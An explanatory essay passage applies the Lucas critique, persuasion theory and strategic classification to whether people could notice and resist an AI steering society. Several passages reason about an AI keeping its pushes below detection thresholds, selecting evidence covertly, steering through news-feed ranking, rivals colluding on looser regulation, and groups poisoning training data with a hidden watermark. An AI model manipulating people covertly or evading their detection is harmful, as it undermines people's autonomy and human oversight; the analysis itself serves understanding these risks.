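In 1958 A. W. Phillips showed that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low, using figures from 1861 to 1957. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a rough American version for prices. They guessed that stable prices would go with unemployment of 5 to 6%, and that getting unemployment down to 3% would mean inflation of 4 to 5% a year. They warned that the curve might shift, but many readers treated it as a menu from which a government could choose. These are the official annual averages for the United States, in percent:

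| Year | Unemployment | Consumer price inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| 1965 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 1969 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 1971 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| 1975 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 1979 | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| 1983 | 9.6 | 3.2 |

During the 1960s the economy moved along the kind of curve that Samuelson and Solow had drawn. Unemployment stayed below 4% each year from 1966 to 1969, but inflation rose every year, from 2.9% to 5.5%. By 1968 Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had each argued that this tradeoff would not last, because people would come to expect the higher inflation. Unemployment was almost the same in 1971 and 1979, but inflation was about seven percentage points higher in 1979.

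Friedman and Phelps made their prediction while the Phillips curve still seemed to hold, which is good evidence that expectations matter. The figures alone are weaker evidence, because oil prices rose steeply in 1973–74 and again in 1979, and more expensive oil can raise both inflation and unemployment whatever people expect.

It is also unclear how far the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to exploit the curve. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) cites John Taylor's estimate that the Fed raised interest rates by only 0.81 points for each extra point of inflation between 1960 and 1979, compared with 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997. If rates rise by less than inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, which encourages spending and pushes inflation up further. The Fed's weaker response in the earlier period could have been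 a misjudgement rather than a deliberate decision to accept higher inflation in exchange for more jobs.

### Britain's money supply

In the 1960s, the amount of money people in Britain held seemed to follow incomes and interest rates closely enough for Bank of England economists to estimate equations for it. In 1971 the Bank abolished its ceilings on bank lending and expected to control the money supply through interest rates instead. Broad money, which includes most bank deposits, then grew by roughly a quarter in 1972 and again in 1973, much faster than the equations implied. Goodhart made his remark about collapsing regularities in 1975, after this experience.

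The government began to announce targets for the money supply the following year anyway. In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government set a target of 7 to 11% for the first year's growth in broad money, but actual growth was nearly 20%. High interest rates and a deep recession still brought inflation down from 18% in 1980 to below 5% in 1983. The government reached its main goal even though the pattern had failed as a guide, but many people lost their jobs.

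Much of this breakdown had little to do with expectations, so it shows the effects of new rules and of gaming at least as much as it supports the Lucas critique. The 1971 reform let banks compete for deposits, which made deposits more attractive to hold. From late 1973 the Bank at times penalised banks whose deposits grew too fast, so they arranged credit in forms that the money figures left out. When the Bank dropped the penalties in 1980, this credit moved back into forms that the figures counted, and the figures jumped.

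### Looking for breaks

People remember dramatic failures, so a few famous episodes cannot show how often patterns break. Ericsson and Irons (*The Lucas Critique in Practice*, 1995) tried to find out by collecting every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper and recording the evidence each gave. They found virtually no evidence that confirmed the critique, and numerous studies that counted against it for particular economic relations.

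Those studies used a "super exogeneity" test. The researcher first checks that policy changed, for example that the money supply began to follow a different course, and then checks whether the equation for people's behaviour changed as well. If only policy changed, the critique does not apply to that equation over that period. Ericsson and Irons illustrated the test with the British demand for money, the same kind of relation that had prompted Goodhart's remark, and concluded that the critique failed there.

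*Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) used American data from 1966 to 1997 to compare the kind of model Lucas had criticised with the kind economists built in response. One model was backward-looking and predicted inflation and output from their own recent values and from interest rates. The others were forward-looking, with equations derived from the decisions of people with rational expectations. Estrella and Fuhrer tested whether each model's equations had changed at three dates when policy may have changed: 1979, when Paul Volcker's Federal Reserve began its campaign against inflation, 1982 and 1987.

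The backward-looking model passed the test of whether its equations stayed constant. If they had, changes as large as the measured ones would have occurred by chance between 19% and 66% of the time, depending on the dates. For the simplest forward-looking model, the chance was less than one in ten million. A more flexible version did better but still failed, with chances between 0.15% and 4.9%. After 1979, the backward-looking model's predictions of inflation had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual figures, compared with −0.90 for the simplest forward-looking model.

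This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to escape the Lucas critique by modelling decisions, since a model can have the right form and still describe people's aims or expectations wrongly. But the backward-looking model was not fully stable either. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely date of a break instead of fixing one beforehand, they found a break in the second quarter of 1983, with about a 2% chance that it was a fluke. They concluded that none of the models could be considered stable over the whole period.

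### Could the tests have found a break?

The lack of evidence means little if the tests would have missed a real break. Jesper Lindé checked this by building an artificial economy in which the critique was true by design. In his thesis, *Essays on the Effects of Fiscal and Monetary Policy* (1999), he estimated separate rules for the growth of the American money supply under three heads of the Federal Reserve: Arthur Burns, Volcker and Alan Greenspan. The rules differed considerably. Only about an eighth of an unusual rise in money growth carried over to the next year under Burns, compared with about three quarters under Greenspan.

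Lindé put these rules into the artificial economy and confirmed that its behaviour changed significantly when the rule did. He then applied the super exogeneity test to the demand for money and to consumer spending, and far too often it found no change. He concludes in the published version, *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001), that the test cannot detect the critique in small samples. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's artificial economy was a type that reproduces real business cycles poorly, and that economists no longer had much interest in the simple equations he tested.

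Rudebusch ran a similar experiment with a model estimated from American data. He varied how far people looked ahead, from not at all to implausibly far, and switched between policy rules that other economists had estimated for the periods before and after about 1980. For each case, he simulated 5,000 histories, each with 30 years under the old rule followed by 30 under the new one. He then estimated a backward-looking model from the simulated data and applied the Chow test, which checks whether separate equations for the two periods fit much better than one equation for both.

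In the cases where people looked ahead, the test typically found a break in about 6% of histories, and never in more than 15.8%. Such a test raises a false alarm 5% of the time even if nothing has changed. The estimated equations had also moved little, so Rudebusch did not attribute the scarcity of breaks to the test alone. He thought the changes in policy had been substantial, but that the patterns were fairly insensitive to them. A change in how the bank sets interest rates disturbs the patterns more when rates have a stronger effect on spending. When he roughly doubled that effect, the test found a break up to 45% of the time.

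*The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) found a flaw in the Chow test, which checks whether an equation changed between two periods. The test assumes that the equation's random errors are equally large in both periods, but the American economy became much calmer after the early 1980s. Because the test measures a change against the errors of both periods combined, the large errors of the 1970s can hide a change that would be clear when compared with the smaller errors that came later.

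Lubik and Surico ran 20,000 simulations in which the central bank switched from a weak response to inflation to a strong one. The ordinary test found the resulting break in the inflation equation 9% of the time. A second test, which allowed for the change in noise, found it 45% of the time. For the output equation, detection rose only from 3% to 17%. When they roughly doubled the length of the data, the second test found the inflation break 78% of the time.

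Given these figures, the near absence of confirmed breaks that Ericsson and Irons reported is weak evidence that patterns are stable. If ten independent studies each had a 9% chance of finding a real break, there would be a 39% chance that all ten missed it. If each had a 45% chance, that would fall to about 1 in 400. These calculations are only a rough guide, because real studies use various tests and often share data.

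Lubik and Surico then applied their improved test to American data from 1960 to 2005 and found breaks that the ordinary test had missed. They dated the change in policy to 1980, in the inflation equation to 1981, and in the output equation to the second quarter of 1983. Estrella and Fuhrer had found the same quarter by a different method. The timing fits the critique, but it doesn't prove that the new policy caused the other changes.

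Rudebusch and the team of Lubik and Surico disagree partly about how to treat the 1970s. In models like theirs, if a central bank raises interest rates by less than the rise in inflation, many different paths of inflation can come true because people expect them. Rudebusch's method needed a stable economy, so he raised the estimated response of interest rates to inflation from 0.81 to 1.1, which removed this possibility. Lubik and Surico kept it. In their main simulation, the response rose from 0.4 to 1.5, which ruled out these self-fulfilling paths. When they instead raised the response from 1.5 to 2.5, a change of almost the same size, their improved test found the break in the inflation equation only 23% of the time. The size of a policy change is therefore an imperfect guide to how much it will disturb existing patterns, because a change can matter more if it crosses a threshold beyond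 which people have to form their expectations differently.

### Modest interventions

Eric Leeper and Tao Zha proposed in 2003 that policymakers can often ignore the Lucas critique if their interventions are modest. People are used to small, unexplained departures from a central bank's normal behaviour. If the bank sets interest rates a quarter of a point higher than they expected, they will probably see this as ordinary variation and keep expecting the same policy. Since their expectations have not changed, the old pattern should still predict what they do.

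A simplified version of Leeper and Zha's check compares the total of a series of surprises with the total that ordinary variation would produce. If a bank's monthly surprises are random, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, their total over n months has a standard deviation of 0.25√n. Suppose the bank secretly raises rates by 0.25 points more than people expect every month. The surprises total 1 point after four months, or two standard deviations, and 3 points after a year, or about three and a half. By then, people would have good reason to think the policy had changed.

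If the bank pushes half as hard each month, the surprises take 16 months to reach two standard deviations, by which time they add up to 2 points. A patient steerer can push further in total before its actions look unusual, but it has to wait much longer. The calculation assumes that observers know what is normal and keep a running total. Many people do neither, though a few professionals who do both could alert the rest.

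Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, show that economists still treat the critique as a limit on the size and duration of interventions. They accept that a policymaker can use past data to plan a series of surprises, but only if the interventions are modest and brief. They tested this on the Federal Reserve's position at the start of 2006, when it had to choose interest rates for the next eight quarters. The path that looked best required large surprises for several quarters in a row, and they doubted that people would keep being surprised.

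Kitagawa and Martinalli also used simulations to compare two ways of choosing a policy. One treats estimates of how people respond as exact, as economists often do, and the other allows for uncertainty in them. They measured how much worse each did than a policymaker who knew the true responses. The typical shortfall from treating the estimates as exact was almost eight times as large as the other method's when the policy came as a series of surprises, and three times as large when it was announced in advance. An AI steering a society can therefore seriously harm its own plans by searching for the best action based on an imprecisely measured pattern, even if the pattern has not changed.

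### Predicting a rule that nobody has tried

Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf published a method in 2023 for predicting the effects of a new policy rule from past surprises. It assumes that people care about the path they expect interest rates to take, not the rule that produces it. A household that expects rates of 5% this year and 4% next year would therefore make the same choices whichever rule produced those rates. A researcher who knows how people responded to several kinds of surprise can then combine those surprises to imitate the path a new rule would produce.

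An invented example shows how. Suppose that under the present rule, a rise in oil prices adds 4 points to inflation this year and 3 next year, and the bank responds by raising interest rates by 1 point this year and half a point next year. The government is considering a stricter rule, under which the bank would raise rates by one point for each extra point of inflation. The records contain two kinds of surprise:

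- An unexpected rise in rates of 1 point this year lowers inflation by 0.25 points this year and 0.5 next year.
- News that rates will be 1 point higher next year lowers inflation by 0.5 points in both years, because people react to the news at once.

The researcher predicts the effect of a new rule that no government has used by finding the mixture of surprises that makes the rule hold. In this example, the mixture is two units of the surprise rise and one unit of the news. Interest rates are up 3 points this year and 1.5 next year. Inflation is up 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3 points this year and 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 next year, so rates match inflation in both years, as the rule requires.

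The method avoids the Lucas critique because both surprises happen at the start. People learn the whole expected path then and can plan around it, so the prediction does not depend on surprising them again later. According to Kitagawa and Martinalli, the method works for a large class of models in which responses are proportional to the size of the policy. It would fail in Lucas's own model of inflation. In that model, an erratic policy makes sellers pay less attention to prices, and the expected path does not capture this effect of the policy rule.

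It also needs suitable surprises in the records. A path that covers eight quarters could require eight kinds of surprise, but Kitagawa and Martinalli had only three for their American example, so they could control the announced path only at some dates. An AI with the power to run experiments could create the surprises it lacked. That would partly answer the objection that a steerer has no data on untried policies, provided the new policy combines things people have already responded to.

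### The thermostat problem

A pattern can also disappear because someone is successfully controlling the outcome. Suppose each unit of fuel a heater burns adds 2 degrees to the temperature inside a house, which would otherwise match the temperature outside, and a thermostat keeps the house at 20 degrees. The heater burns 5 units when it is 10 degrees outside and 10 units when it is 0 degrees. Because the indoor temperature never changes, the records show no connection between it and fuel use. An analyst who knew only these records might decide that the heater was useless and switch it off. In 2003, Milton Friedman used the analogy of a thermostat to explain how the Federal Reserve had stabilised inflation.

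The same thing happens when control is imperfect. Let s be a disturbance that would push inflation away from its target, ŝ the bank's forecast of it, and b the effect of each unit of the bank's action, u. The bank chooses u = −ŝ/b to cancel the disturbance it expects. The remaining gap between inflation and its target is

s + bu = s − ŝ,

which is simply the bank's forecast error. A good forecaster's errors are unrelated to its forecasts, because otherwise it could use the relation to improve them. Its actions depend only on its forecasts, so they are unrelated to the remaining gap too. The better the bank uses its information, the less its actions appear to matter.

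This complicates the evidence for the Lucas critique. In Lubik and Surico's simulations, the firmer policy by itself cut the standard deviation of inflation by 67%. It also cut inflation's persistence, or how much high inflation carries over from one quarter to the next, from 0.69 to 0.29. An analyst who used past inflation to predict future inflation would have found that the pattern had largely broken down, but for the bank this was a success. The breaks that Lubik and Surico found in real data likewise came as the Federal Reserve was bringing inflation under control.

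An observer can tell success from failure by checking whether the outcome stays close to the steerer's target. She can also look for accidents, such as someone knocking the thermostat. If the house then gets cold, the heater evidently works. The surprises in McKay and Wolf's method are useful for the same reason. They are departures from the bank's usual response, so they show what its actions do.

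### Steering in public

Modern central banks try to control expectations openly. New Zealand introduced the first formal inflation target in 1990, and Britain followed in 1992. Each country's central bank announces the inflation rate it wants, publishes its forecasts and explains its decisions. Lucas recommended similar openness. If people believe the target, they build it into wages and prices, which makes the target easier to hit.

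The invented economy from the discussion of the Lucas critique shows how people's trust in the inflation target helps the central bank. Unemployment there is 6% when inflation matches expectations, and rises by half a point for each point that inflation falls below them. Suppose an accident raises inflation from 2% to 4% for a year. If people trust the target and still expect 2% afterwards, the bank can bring inflation back to 2% with unemployment at 6%. If they have come to expect 4%, the same step raises unemployment to 7%.

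From 1997 the head of the Bank of England had to write an open letter to the government whenever inflation was more than a percentage point from its target, and the first letter was not needed until 2007. But inflation also became low and stable in the United States, which had no official target until 2012, so announcing a target cannot be the only reason Britain's inflation was stable.

Inflation after the pandemic was a harder test. American inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022 and was down to 3.0% a year later, with unemployment at 3.6% in both months. When the Federal Reserve brought inflation down in the early 1980s, unemployment rose above 10%. We would expect this difference if people in 2022 still trusted the Federal Reserve to restore low inflation. But supply shortages were also easing, which would have reduced inflation whatever people believed.

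Inflation targeting shows that people can know they are being steered without defeating the policy. Most people gain from stable prices, and a firm that bets against a credible target is likely to set the wrong prices. The central bank can also raise interest rates if people doubt the target. A policymaker whose aim would hurt people could not count on the same cooperation. When people trust the target, the bank faces the same temptation policymakers faced in the 1960s, to lower unemployment briefly through surprise inflation. Inflation stays stable partly because the bank does not do this.

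### A matter of degree

On this evidence, patterns break by degree, depending mostly on the size, novelty and duration of the intervention. Whoever is steering can judge size and novelty beforehand by comparing the plan with what people have already experienced, but may not see a threshold until after crossing it. Duration is harder to manage because people come to notice even a small push if it always goes in the same direction.

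If an AI sent families slightly better-timed reminders to save water, a model built on past reminders would probably remain accurate, because families had received many like them. But if the AI charged each household a different price for water and changed it every hour, the old records would be of little use in predicting what people would do once they had worked out how it set the prices.

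## Whether people notice being steered and can adapt in time

People's reactions protect them from a steerer only if they, or institutions acting for them, notice the influence, have a reason to resist it, and respond before the steerer learns to allow for their response. People can eventually notice that a central bank keeps surprising them, because its interest rate is public. They would have much less evidence of an AI's influence if it changed the order of their news feeds.

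Personal experience rarely reveals a small push. Suppose a platform's ranking raises a candidate's support from 50% to 51% among the people who see it. A researcher would have to compare about 39,000 people who saw the altered ranking with 39,000 who did not to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The platform could do this easily, but outsiders usually could not because they don't know who saw which ranking.

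### How fast markets learn

Stock markets should adapt faster than almost any other part of society, because anyone who spots a pattern in prices can make money from it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 patterns that academics had published, such as the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising. For most patterns, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares expected to do best and betting against the fifth expected to do worst. The return averaged 0.58% a month over the years the original studies covered. They estimated that it was 26% lower than in that period between the end of a study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication.

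Part of the first drop probably came from patterns that were flukes in the original data. Trading on early drafts may also have contributed, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that flukes could explain. They attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the patterns and traded on them. After publication, investors bet more against the shares the patterns disfavoured, as we would expect if they were reading the research. Returns also fell less where trading was expensive or risky.

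Even here, adaptation was slow and incomplete. The original studies covered nearly 27 years on average, so many patterns had presumably lasted for decades despite professional investors searching for them. Returns fell no further in the first two years after publication, and the larger declines came in the third and fourth. About two fifths of the original return remained. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, examined 241 such patterns in 39 countries' stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. They suggest that barriers to trading preserve the patterns elsewhere.

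Voters and shoppers are less likely than traders to adapt quickly. A trader who finds a mispriced share can bet a large sum on it, and her trades correct the price for people who never noticed the mistake. A voter who realises that a campaign is exploiting her fears can change only her own vote, and a shopper who spots a false discount doesn't stop the shop from fooling other customers. The trader also sees her profit or loss every day, while the voter may never find out whether the other candidate would have been better.

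Fehr and Tyran (2005) note in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* that consumers and workers are not forced out of the market for choosing badly. Economists often argue that traders who keep making mistakes lose their money and drop out, but Fehr and Tyran doubt that this argument is reliable even in finance, because irrational traders sometimes take bigger risks and earn more.

Institutions can partly make up for this. A newspaper that exposes a misleading campaign warns many voters at once. An opposing party has an even stronger motive to expose the campaign, but may prefer to copy its tactics if they work.

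### Influence that fades

Some influence wears off whether or not anyone notices it. In 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied when and how heavily the governor of Texas advertised on television in different parts of the state, while interviewing about 1,000 voters a day. The advertisements affected voting preferences strongly but briefly. Voters probably forgot the advertisements rather than deciding to resist them. A campaign can counter forgetting by repeating its message or by saving its money for the last few days before the election.

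Hunt Allcott and Todd Rogers found more lasting effects in a 2014 study of letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. Households cut their use after each of the first few letters and then slipped back, but these swings shrank over time. Households were still responding after two years, and when the letters then stopped, the effect faded by only 10 to 20% a year. The letters were open about their purpose, but few people have a reason to resist advice that lowers their bills.

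People adapt when influence wastes their time. Henning Hohnhold and two colleagues at Google reported in 2015 that people who had seen poor advertisements in search results became less likely to click on later ones. Google measured this response, built a model to predict it from short experiments, and then halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search results. The users' reaction made it costly for Google to annoy them, though it did not defeat Google's attempt to influence them. An AI trying to steer people for years might face the same constraint and have to offer them something they valued.

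### When it pays to defy a forecast

The economist W. Brian Arthur invented a problem in which everyone has a reason to defy a shared forecast. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994), 100 people decide each week whether to go to a bar modelled on El Farol in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come. They can't consult one another, and they know only how many people came in past weeks. If they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, whereas nobody goes if they all expect a crowd.

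Arthur simulated this on a computer. He gave each person several simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and each person acted on whichever rule had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept changing from week to week. Regular cycles soon disappeared, because people who used a cycle to predict a crowd stayed at home. But average attendance always settled at 60. People's reactions made attendance hard to forecast for a particular Thursday but easy to forecast on average, and the average might be all the bar's owner needs to plan a year's beer orders.

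This result depends on people using different rules. Arthur notes that if every rule could only predict attendance below 60, all 100 people would come every week. He leaves readers to consider what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. People who all relied on one AI's public forecast would be using the same rule, so they would all go or all stay at home.

The AI could avoid this by advising each person privately instead of publishing a forecast. Suppose it tells 59 people to go and 41 to stay at home. Nobody gains by ignoring the advice if everyone else follows it. The 59 have a good evening, while anyone else who turned up would be the 60th guest and make the bar too crowded to enjoy. The AI would then decide who went each week, and people would obey it out of self-interest. They might rebel if the same 41 always had to stay at home, but an AI that rotated the places fairly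 could probably keep their cooperation.

People want to use the messaging app their friends use, so they gain by following a shared forecast. If a trusted forecaster predicts that everyone will move to a new app by summer, each person has a reason to move. Even people who suspect that the forecaster owns the app do too, if they expect their friends to believe the forecast.

Fehr and Tyran argue that this difference often determines whether a few alert people can correct everyone else's mistakes. If a false forecast sends 20 extra people to the bar, 20 alert regulars can stay home, and attendance will be the same as before. If a false forecast moves 20 people to a new app, their alert friends have a reason to follow them, which spreads the mistake. A mistake also tends to hurt the person who makes it less when others imitate it, so that person has less reason to stop making it.

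One experiment tested part of this by having groups of four people set prices for imaginary firms. Each did best by charging more when the others charged more. Halfway through, the experimenters openly cut the money supply by two thirds, which meant the average price should have fallen from 18 to 6. When the payoff tables showed sums of money not adjusted for the price level, prices fell slowly, although everyone had the information needed to work out the new price. *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* compares this with a game in which each firm does best by charging less when the others charge more, and finds that prices there adjusted extremely quickly.

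### Persuading a judge who knows the method

Someone who knows exactly how she is being steered may still go along with it. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full results honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and that he designed it to get as many convictions as possible.

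Without any evidence, the judge would acquit everyone. After a perfect investigation, she would convict only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a deliberately imprecise test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of these 60 people are innocent, but by her standard convicting them is no worse than acquitting them, so she convicts all 60 and acquits the other 40, who are all innocent. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she settles ties in the prosecutor's favour. If she did not, he could make the test slightly more precise and get almost as many convictions.)

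The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 of 100 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. The evidence hasn't made her more accurate, but ignoring it wouldn't either. Understanding the prosecutor's motives doesn't help her unless she can also get better evidence, for example by ordering her own tests.

The same reasoning limits what the prosecutor can achieve. A judge who interprets evidence correctly may become more or less sure of guilt in a particular case, but on average her belief must stay at 30%. In the example, she is 50% sure of guilt in 60% of cases and 0% sure in the rest, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If p is the share of defendants who are guilty and t is how sure she must be before she convicts, the share she convicts can't exceed

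p/t,

as long as p is less than t. With p at 0.3 and t at 0.5, this gives 60%. If she had to be 90% sure, the prosecutor could get at most 33%. If only 3% of defendants were guilty and she had to be 50% sure, he could get 6%. Selective evidence can therefore move people a long way when they are already close to acting, but not when they think a claim unlikely or demand strong proof.

To reach this limit, the prosecutor has to know what the judge believes. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who does not know how common guilt is, although the judge does. Suppose he designs his test for a guilt rate of 30%, but the true rate is 25%. Out of every 100 defendants, the test incriminates 25 who are guilty and about 32 who are innocent. Fewer than half of those incriminated are guilty, so the judge acquits everybody. A cautious prosecutor could use a test that incriminates all the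 guilty but only a third of the innocent. This would get convictions in 50% of cases if the true rate were 25%, and in 53% if it were 30%. Better forecasts of what an audience believes would let a persuader be less cautious. People could make such forecasts harder by not revealing how much proof they require.

The limit also depends on the judge knowing how the prosecutor chose the evidence. If she wrongly thought the test never incriminated innocent people, he could use one that incriminated everyone and convict all 100 defendants. Covert selection is therefore much more dangerous than selection that people understand.

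A persuader who can falsify results may do worse if people know he can. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies reports that the persuader can sometimes influence. Suppose the prosecutor can secretly replace half of the reports with ones that say "guilty", and the rest come from a perfect test. Out of 100 defendants, the reports then incriminate all 30 who are guilty and 35 of the 70 who are innocent. Most of the people they incriminate are innocent, so a judge who knew how often he cheated would acquit everyone. He could no longer mislead her, but she would also be ignoring the reports that were true.

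### Opponents who reason back

The judge reacts to the evidence without trying to outguess the prosecutor. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) considers two players who each try to anticipate the other. Every day, each player puts down a penny, heads or tails up. The first player wins a prize if the pennies match, and the second wins if they differ. The prizes are treats such as ice cream or a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one.

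Suppose the first player studies the past moves, predicts that his opponent will play tails, and plays tails to match. If she is a good forecaster, she predicts this and plays heads, which makes his prediction wrong. Both players can forecast well only if at least one of them intends to choose at random, so that there are only probabilities to forecast.

A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both options seem equally good to her. In Foster and Young's example, the second player thinks there is a 12.7% chance that her opponent will play heads. Her tastes for the four possible treats would have to make her two options exactly equal at that forecast. Tastes can take any value within a range, but a given stage of the game allows only a finite number of forecasts, so the chance of an exact tie is zero. Foster and Young prove that the problem remains when players think about the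 future, whatever method they use to learn. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other.

Foster and Young's theorem is a weak defence against an AI, because the player who never learns to predict could be the human. The proof also assumes that both players are perfectly rational, which people are not, and that they learn only from each other's moves. An AI that had read someone's messages would have other evidence about her tastes. Foster and Young also point out that an outside observer may still find regular averages in the play, and an AI steering a whole population may need only those averages.

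Deliberately choosing at random is a better defence, because it works even against a perfect forecaster of human habits. If customs officers search every fourth lorry, a smuggler who spots the pattern will never lose a load. If they instead draw lots for each lorry, with a one-in-four chance of a search, he will lose a quarter of his loads on average, however clever he is. But this defence is useful only when being predictable is the danger. A voter who wants a new school gains nothing by tossing a coin in the polling booth, and if ten million voters did so, the vote shares would be easy to forecast because they would be almost equal.

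### Acting together on an algorithm

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that when an AI relearns people's behaviour every hour and people change their habits over months, people can act first and leave the AI to react. Suppose an email company retrains its spam filter every couple of hours, while spammers change their messages once a week. Today's filter will soon be replaced, so the spammers do better to write messages that will get through after the filter has adjusted to them.

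Ride-hailing drivers have used this method. Zrnic and colleagues cite research finding that drivers sometimes log off together so that the pricing algorithm detects a shortage and raises fares. They log back on once fares rise. The algorithm's speed helps them, because a company that reviewed fares monthly would not have reacted.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeated interaction between a forecaster and people settles at the best outcome for the slower side, the leader, given how the faster side will respond. The two sides must adapt at sufficiently different speeds, and people must learn reasonably well from experience. An operator that can tell how fast people adapt can therefore lead by updating its forecaster more slowly, but it may prefer to let people lead, because both sides do better that way in one common type of prediction problem. People therefore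 don't always have to adapt faster than a forecaster, but if they adapt more slowly, they need to know how it will react to them.

They may also need to act as a group. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a theorem about how large such a group has to be. Suppose some of the people who make videos for a platform put the same hidden watermark in their work and arrange for the marked videos to get top ratings. An algorithm trained on these data learns to expect top ratings for any video with the watermark. If α is the group's share of the data and ξ is the share of ordinary videos that would carry the mark anyway, the chance that the algorithm gives a marked video the rating they want is at least

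1 − ξ(1 − α)/α.

If the group supplies 1% of the data and one in a thousand ordinary videos has the mark, the group's chance of success is at least 90%. If the mark is ten times rarer, the chance is at least 99%. If promotion by the platform is worth $100 a month to a video maker, a chance of at least 90% is worth at least $90 a month. The group gains more on a platform with more influence over its audience, because promotion there is worth more.

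The theorem assumes that the platform trains on whatever data it receives. A platform that found the watermark could remove it or ignore the marked videos. The group's members must also consistently use the same mark and keep it secret enough that it stays rare. Small, organised groups can meet these requirements more easily than the general public. A political campaign or a rival AI could use the same method to corrupt a forecaster that people rely on.

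### Rival forecasters

If several AIs can forecast a population, competition between them might limit what any one of them can do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a simple model in which two companies that offer perfectly substitutable services have no power to steer users, because users lose nothing by leaving a service that asks too much of them. Similarly, two shops that sell identical goods can't charge more than the competitive price. In the same model, a company has the most power when it has no competitors, and the ability to personalise predictions increases a company's power.

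Real services are seldom perfect substitutes. Someone who has used an AI assistant for years may not want to lose the information it has about her, even if a rival is equally capable. She also has no reason to leave over steering she hasn't noticed. If she enjoys what it tells her, competition for users could even favor assistants that steer.

Rivals with opposite aims can also protect people, because each can supply evidence that the other leaves out. In the prosecutor's example, suppose a defence lawyer can order further tests on the 60 defendants whom the first test incriminated. She needs only a test that proves one of them guilty. The other 59 then include 29 guilty people and 30 innocent ones, so the judge acquits all 59, and convictions fall from 60 to one. The prosecutor's best response is to use a perfect test from the start, which gets him 30 convictions that no further evidence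 can undo. The judge then reaches the right verdict every time, although neither lawyer was trying to help her.

Relying on AIs to expose each other's attempts to steer people requires AIs with opposing interests, like lawyers on opposite sides of a case. Two AIs that compete for customers might both benefit from looser regulation of AI, and neither would then warn people about the other's campaign for it. AIs trained on similar data may also share blind spots, so that none of them detects what the others miss.

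Rival AIs can also counter each other's influence only if the same people hear both. Suppose half of a population listens only to one AI and half only to its rival. One AI might move its followers five points towards a policy while the other moves its followers five points away. The two halves would then be ten points further apart, but the national average would not change, so a pollster who looked only at that average would see no sign of steering.

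Even when rivals push the same people in opposite directions, their effects may not cancel exactly. Suppose each push moves a vote by one point on average, with a standard deviation of half a point, and the two vary independently. The net effect averages zero, but its standard deviation is about 0.7 points. That could decide a close election for either side, without either having controlled the result.

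## How well AI predicts what people will do when someone intervenes

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, entrants give probabilities for about fifty future events, such as who will win Nepal's election (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). On 20 August, before the summer 2026 contest closed, an AI was leading and people held second and third place (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). AI systems finished in the top two places. No AI had won before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

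Luck can decide a contest with so few questions, so a comparison between teams is more informative. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The choice of bots also matters, because a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points.

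The Forecasting Research Institute runs another comparison, ForecastBench, on which a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 and one who is always certain and always right scores 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.9 for the typical "superforecaster" (a person with an exceptional forecasting record), 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems answered different ones later. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the institute, concludes only that parity is likely. Harford also points out that a score of 69 is much better than guessing but far from omniscience.

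These contests measure only baseline forecasting, not steering. The forecasts are published, but very few of the people concerned see them or act on them. A probability that a bot enters on Metaculus, for example, has almost no effect on how people in Nepal vote. The organisers can also score forecasts only against what happened. If a government leaves fuel tax alone, nobody finds out who was right about what a tax cut would have done.

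### Conditional and causal forecasts

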